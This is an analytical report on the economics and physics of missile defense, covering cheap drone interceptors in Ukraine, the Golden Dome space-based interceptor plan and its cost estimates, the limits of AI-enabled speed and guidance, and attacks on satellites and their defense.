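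Another reply is that the attacker may not know the true cost-exchange ratio. Costlow doubts two assumptions behind the Nitze criterion, that the attacker knows this ratio and that it has the money to respond. The ratio depends partly on the defender's hit rate, *p*, which the attacker can only estimate. Suppose the attacker wants ten warheads to get through and expects the defender to take two shots at each missile. If *p* is 0.6, the attacker needs about 63 missiles. If *p* is 0.85, it needs about 444. A cautious attacker would have to build for the higher number, which costs about seven times as much.

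But the attacker can avoid most of that expense if it knows roughly how many interceptors the defender has. One interceptor can destroy at most one missile, so 200 interceptors can't stop more than 200 missiles, however accurate they are. If the attacker fires 210 missiles, at least ten will get through. At $1.7 million each, those 210 missiles cost $357 million, less than half the price of 200 PAC-3 MSEs. An attacker can find outside estimates of American stocks in public sources, but not the real hit rates.

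Uncertainty may still discourage an attacker with little money or few launchers, but a rich one may respond by building more missiles than it needs, the response Nitze's rule was meant to prevent.

AI may also make weapons cheaper to design and build. Lingel recommends rapid prototyping, 3D printing and modular parts for defensive systems, but does not estimate the savings. Attackers can use the same methods, and if prices fall by half on both sides, the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost doesn't change.

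Some of the cheapest new weapons are offensive. CSIS puts the price of LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, at $35,000, and Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. Interceptors cost more now because they need greater speed and better sensors, so they may also have more room for savings. According to CSIS, Navy interceptors have often become cheaper over time, but the price tends to jump when a more capable version arrives.

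### Cheap interceptors against drones

Ukraine can now destroy a Shahed drone for less than the drone costs. President Volodymyr Zelensky puts the cost of destroying one at about $10,000 with interceptor drones, compared with up to $4 million with Patriot, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*. Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, so his figure would cover two or three per kill. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian adviser who says a Shahed costs up to $50,000. At that price, the ratio of interception cost to drone cost is 0.2 with interceptor drones and up to 80 with Patriot.

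Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and its frontline units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). In February, interceptor drones made 70 percent of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region, Just Security reported.

Russia has responded by launching decoys and more drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. If Ukraine spent $10,000 to intercept each drone, including decoys, it would spend about $16,700 per strike drone stopped, still well below the price of a Shahed. The greater danger is that Russia could launch many more drones. *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (DroneXL, 2026)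 puts Russia's production capacity at 404 Shaheds a day and its goal for the end of 2026 at 1,000 a day.

Machine learning probably accounts for only a small share of the savings. In late 2025 the Kyiv Independent described Ukraine's interceptors as drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, so the savings came mainly from cheap aircraft and mass production. A learned seeker that takes over for the final approach could let one pilot handle several interceptors and reduce misses. In the Delft flights, learned homing made three interceptions in six attempts, which shows that it works on cheap hardware but not yet reliably.

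This success doesn't carry over well to ballistic missiles. A Shahed flies at about 50 meters per second and takes some 13 minutes to cover 40 km, which leaves time for a cheap drone to catch it and for another to try if the first misses. A ballistic missile falling at 3 km per second covers the same distance in 13 seconds. To hit it, an interceptor needs a powerful rocket, controls that respond within milliseconds, and a seeker that works at very high speed. Software cannot replace this hardware. In Gaudet's simulations, even a fully learned controller hit only 27 percent of the time when the radome, the cover over the seeker, badly distorted the seeker's signal.

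CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Standard Missiles (SM-3 and SM-6) against ballistic missiles. Cheap interceptors help indirectly when they save those missiles for targets that require them. However, CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots or SM-6s at drones in the 2026 war, so cheap interceptors may save the United States fewer of these missiles than one would expect from the price gap.

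Lasers have an even lower cost per shot, which Mitchell puts at under $10. But Lingel estimates that a ground-based system costs $150 million to $500 million. At $150 million, a laser would pay for itself after replacing about 38 PAC-3 MSEs, but it would take 15,000 drone kills at Ukraine's cost of $10,000 each. Lasers also have a short range and work badly in poor weather, and many have to hold the beam on one spot for some time to do damage. That makes ballistic warheads hard targets, because they cross the last 10 km in about three seconds behind a heat shield built to survive reentry.

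## Can AI make space-based interceptors practical?

Cheap decoys can cancel most of what a defender gains from better guidance, but an attacker can't release them until the missile's engines stop. Before then, during the boost phase, the missile is also a large, bright target that has not yet reached full speed, and one hit can stop every warhead on board. Russia's new Sarmat missile will probably carry about ten warheads.

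A boost-phase layer that stopped only some missiles would still help later defenses. In the earlier classifier example, ten missiles with 90 decoys left 27 objects to shoot at, and GMD would have needed 108 interceptors. If a boost-phase layer had stopped five of the ten missiles, GMD would have faced about 14 objects and needed about 54 interceptors.

An interceptor has to hit the missile before its engines stop, or very soon after. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, point out that destroying the booster may not destroy the warhead. The warhead can continue on a shorter path and land in a country that nobody meant to attack. After burnout the missile begins to release its warheads, and an interceptor that arrives after nine of ten have been released would stop only one.

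Interceptors on land or at sea are rarely close enough to reach their targets in time. One that averages 4 km per second and has two minutes to fly can cover 480 km, but China's missile silos near Hami are about 2,000 km from the nearest coast. A satellite can pass directly over the silos.

### Why most interceptors are always out of reach

The satellite also passes out of range quickly. At an altitude of 400 km, it moves at about 7.7 km per second and circles the Earth every 92 minutes. If its interceptor can reach 600 km, a launch site stays in range for less than three minutes. By the next orbit the Earth has turned, and the satellite crosses North Korea's latitude nearly 2,000 km farther west.

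The defender therefore has to fill a whole band around the Earth with satellites so that a few are always overhead. Lair and colleagues size such constellations with a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It comes down to

*N* = *M* × sin *L* × 4*R*² / *r*²

*M* is the number of missiles launched together from one small area, with one interceptor for each. *R* is the Earth's radius and *r* is the interceptor's reach, so the fraction is the ratio of the Earth's surface area to the area of the circle one interceptor covers. *L* is the highest latitude the satellites have to defend, and sin *L* is the share of the Earth's surface between latitudes *L* north and *L* south.

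For an interceptor reach of 600 km and the northern edge of North Korea, at 42.9 degrees latitude, the formula gives 307 satellites for every interceptor in range at any moment.

### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reached a similar ratio in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026). The defense it describes includes 7,800 space-based interceptors that could engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Taking two shots at each missile requires 20 interceptors in range, or one in 390.

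TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning that an interceptor has three to five minutes to reach a boosting missile, so its satellite has to orbit only 300 to 500 km up. Drag from the thin air there limits the satellite's life to about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each.

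| CBO's estimate over 20 years, in 2026 dollars | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buying the space-based interceptors | $723 billion |
| Operating them | $20 billion |
| Everything else | $448 billion |
| **Total** | **$1,191 billion** |

"Everything else" covers three GMD sites with 60 interceptors each, four sites with SM-3s, 35 regional sites with THAAD, SM-6 and Patriot, and the sensors and networks that connect them. CBO left out space-based interceptors for the midcourse phase, which the Pentagon is also exploring.

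Launch prices lower than CBO assumed would barely change the total. CBO used $500 per kilogram, a price below today's that it thinks new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship can achieve. At that price, launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer.

The estimate also looks bad by Nitze's rule. At CBO's ratio, each additional missile that a rival can launch from the same area at the same time would require 780 more satellites, costing about $17 billion, plus $3.4 billion a year for replacements. If the missile cost $200 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first set of satellites would cost 86 times as much. Launches far apart in place or time are easier to defend against because different satellites would meet them, so an attacker would probably avoid spreading out its launches.

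CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm this defense with the missiles they already have. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, was even more pessimistic. Defense One reported his estimate that about $1 trillion over two decades would buy enough space-based interceptors to stop five missiles.

### The Pentagon's objection

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*, General Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. He said of CBO, "They're not estimating what we're building." In his view, CBO took systems from the early 2000s, meant to defend small areas, and multiplied them to cover a country.

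The gap is partly due to what each side counted. CBO's figure covers 20 years instead of ten. The Pentagon had not published its design, so CBO priced a system that would meet the goals of President Trump's executive order. CBO acknowledged that the real program might be smaller, or that other Pentagon accounts might pay for some of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, gave CBO credit for admitting that it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost.

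Guetlein also complained that CBO had not consulted his office. But David Mosher, CBO's director for national security analysis, said in August that the Pentagon had refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

The objection is strongest for the ground-based layers, where the Pentagon can choose how much of the country to cover. It is weaker for the space layer, since the Pentagon's satellites will follow the same orbits as the ones CBO modeled. The Pentagon could still defend against fewer missiles, build a faster interceptor or pay less for each satellite.

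The price per satellite is the most uncertain of these numbers. At $3 million each instead of CBO's $22 million, the 30,000 satellites would cost $90 billion instead of $660 billion. In today's money, planners in the early 1990s expected to pay $1.3 million to $3.5 million for each interceptor in a similar system, and in 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton proposed one that works out to less than $12 million per interceptor. But Booz Allen's interceptors would weigh only 40 to 80 kg. Lair and colleagues, using the physicist David Wright's method, calculate that a satellite with a 4 km per second interceptor would weigh about 715 kg. CBO's price does not look inflated compared with existing hardware, since GMD's newer kill vehicle cost about $60 million in today's money, though the Pentagon bought few of them.

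Guetlein said that satellites at CBO's price would not meet his program's targets. He has told Congress that the Pentagon won't buy space-based interceptors unless they are affordable and it can produce them in large numbers. He hopes AI, 3D printing and other advances will help industry meet those conditions, but he has not given a target price or estimated how much of the savings would come from AI.

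### What is a faster decision worth?

The clearest way for AI to shrink the constellation is by shortening the delay between the enemy's launch and the defender's shot. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed times the time left after the decision to fire:

*r* = *v* × (*T* − *d*)

where *v* is the interceptor's speed, *T* the missile's burn time and *d* the delay. The constellation formula divides by *r*², so the number of satellites falls with the square of the time left.

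If a missile burns for 180 seconds and an interceptor launches after a 60-second delay, the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly and, at 4 km per second, can reach 480 km. Cutting the delay to 30 seconds gives it 150 seconds and a reach of 600 km. The constellation then shrinks to (120/150)², or 64 percent of its former size. That would cut CBO's figure of 7,800 satellites to about 5,000 and, if costs fell in proportion, its $743 billion to about $475 billion.

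This simplification assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed at once, that the satellites are evenly spread, and that software can save 30 seconds. It also ignores the difference in height between the satellite and the missile.

That last assumption depends on what causes the delay. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defense assumed that clouds could hide a missile until it had climbed to 7 km, which takes a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds and a liquid-fuel one about 45. Working out where the missile was heading would take another 15 to 20 seconds. Software can shorten only this second step. For a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds, removing all 15 seconds of that step would shrink the constellation by 19 percent.

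Lamb's 2026 slides allow more time for analysis, 45 seconds out of 75, and removing all of it would halve the constellation. Both figures are upper limits, because a rocket climbs almost straight up at first, and even perfect software can't clearly tell its direction until it tilts toward its target.

AI would not change the rest of the problem. The satellites would still circle the Earth and atmospheric drag would bring them down within about five years. The interceptor would still need a heavy booster to go faster, and the attacker would still choose the missile's burn time.

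CBO's estimate may also already include most of the gain from fast automation. CBO did not state the delay it assumed, but Lair and colleagues' modeling suggests that it was about 15 seconds. If so, the $743 billion price depends on very fast automation, which can't reduce it much further. With a 45-second delay and a 180-second burn, the same coverage would take about 11,700 satellites instead of 7,800.

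A 15-second delay leaves almost no time for a human decision. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at peaceful space launches or research rockets. An attacker could exploit this by regularly launching cheap, unarmed rockets with exhaust like a real missile's to use up the defense's interceptors. A better classifier might recognize some of these rockets, but it would probably have to track them for longer.

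### When the missile burns faster

The value of speed depends on the missile. Lair and colleagues calculated how many 4 km per second interceptors a constellation would need to have one in range of each missile in three different attacks.

| Attack | Time available before subtracting the delay | 45 s delay | 30 s delay | 15 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean missiles with a hypothetical fast burn | 100 s | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 |
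| 110 Chinese missiles from the Hami silos | 190 s | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 |
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 345 s | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 |

Firing two interceptors at each missile would double every figure. The figures for Sarmat are low because they allow another 100 seconds after burnout for interception, and many of the warheads would have been released by then.

Cutting the decision delay from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number of satellites needed by 58 percent in the North Korean case, 30 percent in the Chinese case and 17 percent in the Russian case. Faster decisions therefore help most against fast-burning missiles. But those missiles also require the most satellites for each one stopped, and stopping four of them would take a larger constellation than stopping 34 Sarmats.

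Suppose the delay is 30 seconds and the attacker shortens its missile's burn from 180 seconds to 100. The interceptor's flying time falls from 150 seconds to 70, and the defender needs 4.6 times as many satellites. Even if software then cut the delay to zero, the defender would still need 2.25 times the original number.

The attacker may not have to give up much to shorten the burn. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel ICBM with a 100-second burn would be only about 5 percent heavier. A report to a panel advising the Reagan administration reportedly said that a missile could burn out in 60 seconds with a payload reduction of less than 20 percent. With a 30-second delay, a 60-second burn would make the required constellation 25 times as large.

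Replacing a missile force takes years, though, and North Korea may not be able to build a fast-burning missile yet. Its Hwasong-18 burns for much longer. Against a small, slower-burning force, a defender could benefit from faster software for some time. Russia is better prepared. Its Topol missile burned for about 186 seconds, and designers reportedly made its successor, the Topol-M, burn much faster to complicate defenses.

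Attackers have other options that don't depend on burn time. They can give each warhead its own small rocket, as Russia did in a 2017 test, so that the warheads separate soon after burnout and one hit no longer destroys several warheads. They can also launch some missiles to use up the nearby interceptors and send others through the gap, although a constellation spread over many orbits would make that harder.

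### Would better aim help more than speed?

CBO assumed two shots at each missile. If one shot were reliable enough, the constellation could be half as large, a bigger reduction than the 36 percent from a faster decision. To match two shots that each have a 70 percent chance of destroying the missile, one shot would need a 91 percent chance. If each of the two had an 85 percent chance, one shot would need almost 98 percent.

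Gaudet's learned controller reached 95 percent in its baseline simulations, but those simulations covered interceptors that steer with fins in the atmosphere. A space-based interceptor would steer with thrusters toward a rocket that is accelerating and dropping its empty stages. A defense that relied on one shot would also have no backup if the satellite carrying the interceptor failed.

Guidance that wastes less fuel could also help. In Wright's estimates, a kill vehicle weighs 30 kg without its propellant and tanks and 95 kg with them. At an interceptor speed of 4 km per second, each kilogram of the fueled kill vehicle accounts for about 7.5 kg of satellite, since a heavier kill vehicle needs a bigger booster. Saving 10 kg of propellant would therefore lighten the satellite by about 75 kg, or a tenth. This would cut launch costs by about $320,000 per satellite at SpaceX's Falcon 9 price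 of roughly $4,200 per kilogram, and by under $40,000 at CBO's launch price.

Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites needed, but they require much larger boosters, which can raise the total cost. For the Hami silos with a 30-second delay, Lair and colleagues found that raising the speed from 4 to 8 km per second cuts the constellation from 27,319 satellites to 7,094. But each satellite then weighs 5,420 kg instead of 715 kg, and the starting cost rises from $118 billion to $171 billion. These totals assume only $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues treat as the extreme low end.

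Software would also have to manage the constellation. SpaceX operates about 10,500 Starlink satellites, so companies already know how to run thousands at once. Missile defense would add finding the few satellites in range of a launch, assigning each one a missile to intercept and sending the order, all within seconds. People could not do this one satellite at a time, so space-based interceptors need some form of automation, whether or not it uses machine learning.

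### From Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

The US Air Force began studying interceptors in orbit in 1961. The idea got the most attention under Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which produced a plan called Brilliant Pebbles in the late 1980s. Each "pebble" was a small kill vehicle with its own sensor for finding missiles, inside a satellite shell that powered and protected it. The first phase was to include 4,600 pebbles.

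Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would meet Nitze's rule. They assumed that interceptors would have 600 seconds to hit the SS-18, the Soviet Union's largest missile, before it released its warheads. Lair and colleagues, using data from a space rocket based on the SS-18, put the time at less than 360 seconds. With a 30-second delay before the interceptors fire, the shorter time alone triples the number needed in orbit. The US government canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

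Trump revived the idea on January 27, 2025, in an order first titled "The Iron Dome for America". It called for a defense against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, with interceptors in orbit that could strike them in the boost phase. That May he put the price at $175 billion and promised systems in less than three years. Guetlein estimated $185 billion in March 2026.

The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, together worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop the interceptors. The companies pay for their own prototypes and compete for prizes at four stages, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone*. The first stage covered designs and component tests on the ground, and Guetlein said in August 2026 that all 12 companies looked set to continue.

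Flight tests should begin in 2027. Each team that passes the second stage will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million, the Arms Control Association reported. The Space Force wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, but its plan for the competition scheduled no intercepts before June 2029. The Pentagon will decide whether to produce the interceptors only after the fourth stage, when the companies have to show that their interceptors work with the rest of Golden Dome.

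In September 2026 Guetlein described two stages for the whole program. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing defenses to protect against a limited attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as lasers and better sensors. The first stage is much narrower than the defense the 2025 order called for, and it does not depend on interceptors in orbit because it uses existing systems.

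Money is a more immediate problem. Congress gave missile defense about $24 billion in a one-time spending law in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. For 2027 the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through a second one-time law and only $398 million in its regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). By October the second law looked unlikely to pass.

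In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion, which would bring the total to a little over half the request, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Their bill would also require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of becoming law. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said she was not worried about the temporary funding law then in force because the program was still working with 2026 money. Trevithick wrote in December that the Republican losses in the midterm elections had made the program's future less certain (*This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, 2026).

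### China's test

China appears to have fired an interceptor in orbit before the United States. In late October 2026, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile toward a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted by Reuters (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and there is no publicly known American test of an interceptor in orbit.

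Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit anything, but The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China Tested a Space-Based Weapon* (2026), reported that China had used the weapon to intercept a missile. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, confirmed on December 5 that China had used a weapon from space and said it had tried to hide the test behind a launch from the ground. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) notes that his remark left it unclear whether the missile launched from the ground was the target or only cover.

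Even a successful intercept test would not settle how many interceptors a defense needs, because the tester can launch the missile just as the satellite passes overhead. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, said China would face the same problem as Golden Dome and would need thousands of interceptors to cover the whole Earth. Threatening another country's satellites takes far fewer, and two of Reuters' sources said US officials also see the Chinese weapon as a danger to American satellites.

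## Does autonomy make satellites easier to attack or to protect?

American officials worry about China's orbital interceptor because a weapon that can reach a missile in its boost phase can usually reach a satellite too, and satellites have long looked like easy targets. A satellite coasts along its orbit with its engine off, so anyone who tracks it for a few passes can calculate where it will be days later. Builders leave off armor because every kilogram costs money to launch, and at closing speeds of several kilometers per second even a small fragment can wreck a satellite. Satellites also carry a fixed supply of propellant, and each maneuver uses some of it.

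A satellite can dodge, but the propellant it needs depends on how much warning it gets. Take a satellite 400 km up that has to be 10 km from where an attacker expects it. A burn along its direction of travel changes the time it takes to circle the Earth, and the difference builds up with every orbit. After a whole number of orbits lasting a total time *t*, a speed change of Δ*v* has moved the satellite by about

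3 × Δ*v* × *t*

With one orbit of warning (92 minutes), a satellite needs to change its velocity by 0.6 meters per second to dodge an attack. With ten orbits, about 15 hours, it needs 0.06 meters per second. With ten minutes, it needs about 17 meters per second, and a missile from the ground can reach low orbit in about that time. Even that dodge may fail, because the missile's kill vehicle also steers.

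### Weapons against satellites

In *The Counterspace Surge* (2026), Samson and Brett, who edit the Secure World Foundation's yearly survey, report that thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

Ground-launched missiles are the best-documented type of anti-satellite weapon. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own dead weather satellites with a missile that later became an operational weapon. The test left more than 2,700 trackable pieces of debris in orbit, most of which will stay there for decades, according to a 2025 US Space Force fact sheet that Erickson reposted in *Latest "Space Threat Fact Sheet" & Annex from Headquarters Space Force Intelligence*. In 2008 a US Navy cruiser destroyed a failing American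 spy satellite with a modified SM-3 interceptor. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Russia's 2021 test produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris.

American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have produced 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, and 2,773 were still in orbit in early 2026, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). The foundation had counted 2,920 in orbit a year earlier. If the Space Force's figure for China was also right, one Chinese test accounted for more than nine tenths of the remaining debris. Debris from tests at lower altitudes falls sooner because the air there is thicker.

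A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that approaches its target and then rams, grabs, jams or shoots at it. China's SJ-21 has a grappling arm, and it docked and undocked with another Chinese satellite, SJ-25, in the second half of 2025. Samson and Brett report that the pair probably practiced refueling, which would be a first. China has not commented. Repair and attack use the same skills, and refueling would ease the propellant limit for both.

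Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal, spoofing replaces it with a false one, and dazzling blinds a satellite's camera with a laser. During protests in January 2026, Iran spoofed Starlink terminals and briefly cut its population off from the internet without touching a satellite. Attackers can also target computers. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war from February 2022 to March 2025.

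A nuclear explosion in orbit would be the least selective attack. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific in its Starfish Prime test, and the radiation it left in orbit damaged several satellites over the following months. Russia is working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, according to Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*.

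So far, armies at war have used only non-destructive methods against satellites. Debris from a destroyed satellite endangers the attacker's satellites as well, and a government can stop jamming when it wants to.

### Chasing a satellite that runs away

Autonomy matters most for co-orbital attacks, which can take hours or days and which the target's operators may notice. Controllers on the ground usually plan each approach, send commands when the attacking satellite is in contact, and wait for data to come back. If the target moves between contacts, the plan is out of date. An attacking satellite that can track its target and replan on board avoids that delay.

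Close approaches between satellites are now routine. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) reports that Chinese and Russian satellites approached other countries' satellites without warning or explanation more than six times between January 2024 and March 2025. In 2025 the United States sent its GSSAP inspection satellites close to three Chinese satellites, and Russian satellites released objects and maneuvered around them. US Space Command has held its first exercise with real spacecraft maneuvering in orbit, Apollo Maneuvers, according to *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026).

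The most detailed public account of a satellite chase comes from the Space Force's Victus Haze exercise. Two companies' satellites, True Anomaly's Jackal and Rocket Lab's Puma, take turns as hunter and target. Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026) reports that the Space Force set goals and boundaries but wrote no script, so neither company knows exactly what the other's satellite will do. Earlier demonstrations mostly used cooperative or dead targets.

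On July 14, 2026, the Space Force ordered Jackal to find and photograph Puma. True Anomaly's *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026) says the crew had a checked plan in under 30 minutes, and Jackal closed in with a series of burns over 23 minutes. Puma then fired its thrusters to get away. Jackal sent its data to the ground, the crew uploaded a new course, and Jackal caught up and took its pictures. Jackal's software estimated Puma's orbit from onboard sensors, but people planned the new course.

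True Anomaly concludes that whichever side completes this cycle faster controls the encounter. That is plausible, but one chase can't establish it, and the company sells the spacecraft. It didn't publish how long the replanning took or how much propellant each side used.

Researchers have published many papers on machine learning for spacecraft but have tested little of it in orbit. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 application papers, of which only three reported tests in orbit, covering two demonstrations. In one, a program trained in simulation turned the small satellite InnoCube to point in a chosen direction. It came within one degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. In the other, a learned program flew Astrobee, a robot on the International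 Space Station, back to its dock. The first attempt ended in a safety recovery, and the second succeeded after an operator started it.

Neither demonstration involved an opponent. The pursuit studies that Lu and colleagues describe, including one of swarms chasing swarms, are simulations, and many make the problem easier for the AI being trained. In one, both sides know each other's orbits. Another tested its pursuers only at team-size ratios similar to those in training. In *Adversarial Pursuits in Cislunar Space* (2025), a low-thrust satellite near the Moon keeps its distance from a pursuer, but the simulation makes the satellite twice as fast as the pursuer.

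### When does better software change the result?

Eddy and colleagues tested this directly, using planning software instead of learned programs. Their planner simulates many sequences of burns, shifts its search toward the ones that work best, carries out the first burn and plans again. They compared it with simple steering rules in 90 combinations of thrust and propellant, running 128 simulated encounters for each.

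In the pursuit game, the hunter starts 300 meters from its target and has 30 minutes to come within 10 meters. It can change its speed by a total of 5 meters per second. When the target did nothing, the best hunter always succeeded. When the target fled at full thrust, the side with more propellant usually won, and using the planner instead of the best simple rule changed the success rate by at least 10 percentage points in only nine of the 90 combinations. The planner could still help a lot when the two sides were closely matched. In one such case, the hunter caught 77 percent of targets with the planner and 13 percent with the best simple rule.

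Poor sensors can erase that advantage. Against fleeing targets with equal thrust and a quarter less propellant, the planner caught 84 percent when it knew their exact position, but 5 percent when its estimate was off by an average of 3.5 meters. A simple rule that aims to reach the target after a fixed time caught about 30 percent in both cases.

Fleeing protects a satellite much better from a grappling arm than from a collision, provided that it detects the hunter in time. A hunter has to match its target's speed to grab it, but not to ram it. In the same closely matched case, when Eddy and colleagues counted only captures at a relative speed of half a meter per second or less, no hunter caught more than 9 percent of fleeing targets.

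Software made a bigger difference to escorts. In the second game, an attacker starts 1 km from a protected satellite and wins by coming within 50 meters of it. A guard starts 200 meters from the protected satellite and wins by coming within 10 meters of the attacker, or by keeping it out until time runs out. When both sides had equal thrust and propellant and the attacker used a planner, the results were:

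| Guard | Successful defenses |
|---|---|
| Idle | 0% |
| Best simple steering rule | 1% |
| Planner | 83% |

The simple guards failed because they kept aiming at an attacker that was still speeding up. Even when the attacker followed a simple rule, two of these guards missed it by 35 to 40 meters and let it through in more than three quarters of encounters. The planning guard predicted where the attacker was heading, met it there and used less propellant. Planning helped attackers too. An attacker using a simple rule from 2 km away rarely got past even an idle guard, while a planning attacker got through 60 percent of the time.

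The 83 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a real escort, because both sides in the guard game always knew each other's exact position and there was only one attacker. Still, the result supports the interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which France, Germany, India and Japan have either begun developing or said they want. But an escort able to intercept an attacker could also attack a satellite, so Samson and Brett count bodyguards as a co-orbital counterspace capability.

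### Noticing the attacker in time

Even a capable satellite or escort needs to know that an attack has begun. Tracking software predicts each satellite's position from its last known orbit and compares the prediction with new radar and telescope measurements. If the two differ by more than the measurement error, the satellite has probably maneuvered. A burn that changes a satellite's speed by 0.6 meters per second produces a 10 km difference within one orbit, so many maneuvers are easy to detect. Machine learning could help by learning each satellite's habits, such as when and by how much it normally corrects its orbit, and flagging departures from them.

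Knowing what a maneuver means is much harder. If software examines 1,000 maneuvers a day and wrongly flags one in a hundred, it raises ten false alarms a day. At the rate of unexplained Chinese and Russian approaches that Eddy and colleagues report, there would be around 700 false alarms for every real approach. Checking how close the maneuvering satellite will come to a valuable one would remove most of them, but inspection, repair and attack can all begin with the same approach.

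Eddy and colleagues hope that open study of these contests will make war in orbit less likely, because bargaining theory predicts that two sides rarely fight a costly war when each is fully informed about the other. Their own results weaken that hope, because changes in sensors, time limits and capture distance altered which software won, and sometimes which side won, and rivals keep the real values secret.

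A satellite could also dodge automatically whenever something approaches. This saves time, but an attacker can use repeated feints to make the satellite waste fuel. If a satellite reserves enough fuel to change its velocity by a total of 60 meters per second, it can move 10 km about 100 times with one orbit of warning each time, but only three times with ten minutes. Early detection therefore also makes it harder for an attacker to use up the satellite's fuel.

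### Safety in numbers

A large constellation accepts that it will lose some satellites. Consider 100 tracking satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km, each of which can see a fraction *f* of the Earth's surface, about 6.8 percent. Accurate tracking with infrared sensors needs at least two satellites in view. If *N* satellites are scattered at random, the chance that at least two can see a given place is

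1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* − *N* × *f* × (1 − *f*)^(*N* − 1)

| Satellites left | Average number in view | Time with at least two in view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 99% |
| 70 | 4.7 | 96% |
| 50 | 3.4 | 86% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 61% |

Losing half the constellation reduces coverage by only 13 percentage points. Real constellations space their satellites more evenly, so they should hold up somewhat better. But if one of a handful of warning satellites in high orbit fails, a whole region can lose coverage.

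The averages assume random losses, but an attacker can choose which satellites to destroy. Only about seven of the 100 satellites can see a particular launch site at any moment, so destroying six just before a launch would leave only one that could see the site. The attacker would have to time the strike closely, because other satellites would move into view within minutes, but it would not need to destroy half the constellation.

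Costs also favor large constellations, at least against ground-launched missiles. If Chinese and Russian missiles cost as much as the SM-3, at $28.7 million each, firing two would cost $57.4 million. The first price in this table is a round figure, and none of the prices includes the cost of launching a replacement satellite.

| Satellite | Price | Cost of two SM-3s as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
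| Large military satellite | $1 billion | 6% |
| Tracking satellite, from the July 2026 order | $49 million | 118% |
| Space-based interceptor at CBO's price | $22 million | 261% |
| Space-based interceptor at $3 million | $3 million | 1,913% |

An attacker with a missile like the SM-3 gains on cost by shooting at billion-dollar satellites but loses by shooting at cheap ones. This reverses the cost-exchange problem of missile defense, because here the attacker fires the interceptors.

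The cost comparison changes for weapons that affect many satellites at once. A nuclear explosion could disable hundreds of them regardless of their price. A jammer on the ground can disrupt whichever satellite passes overhead. A flaw in software that every satellite shares could make them all fail. Autonomy increases this risk because it gives each satellite more software that an intruder could corrupt.

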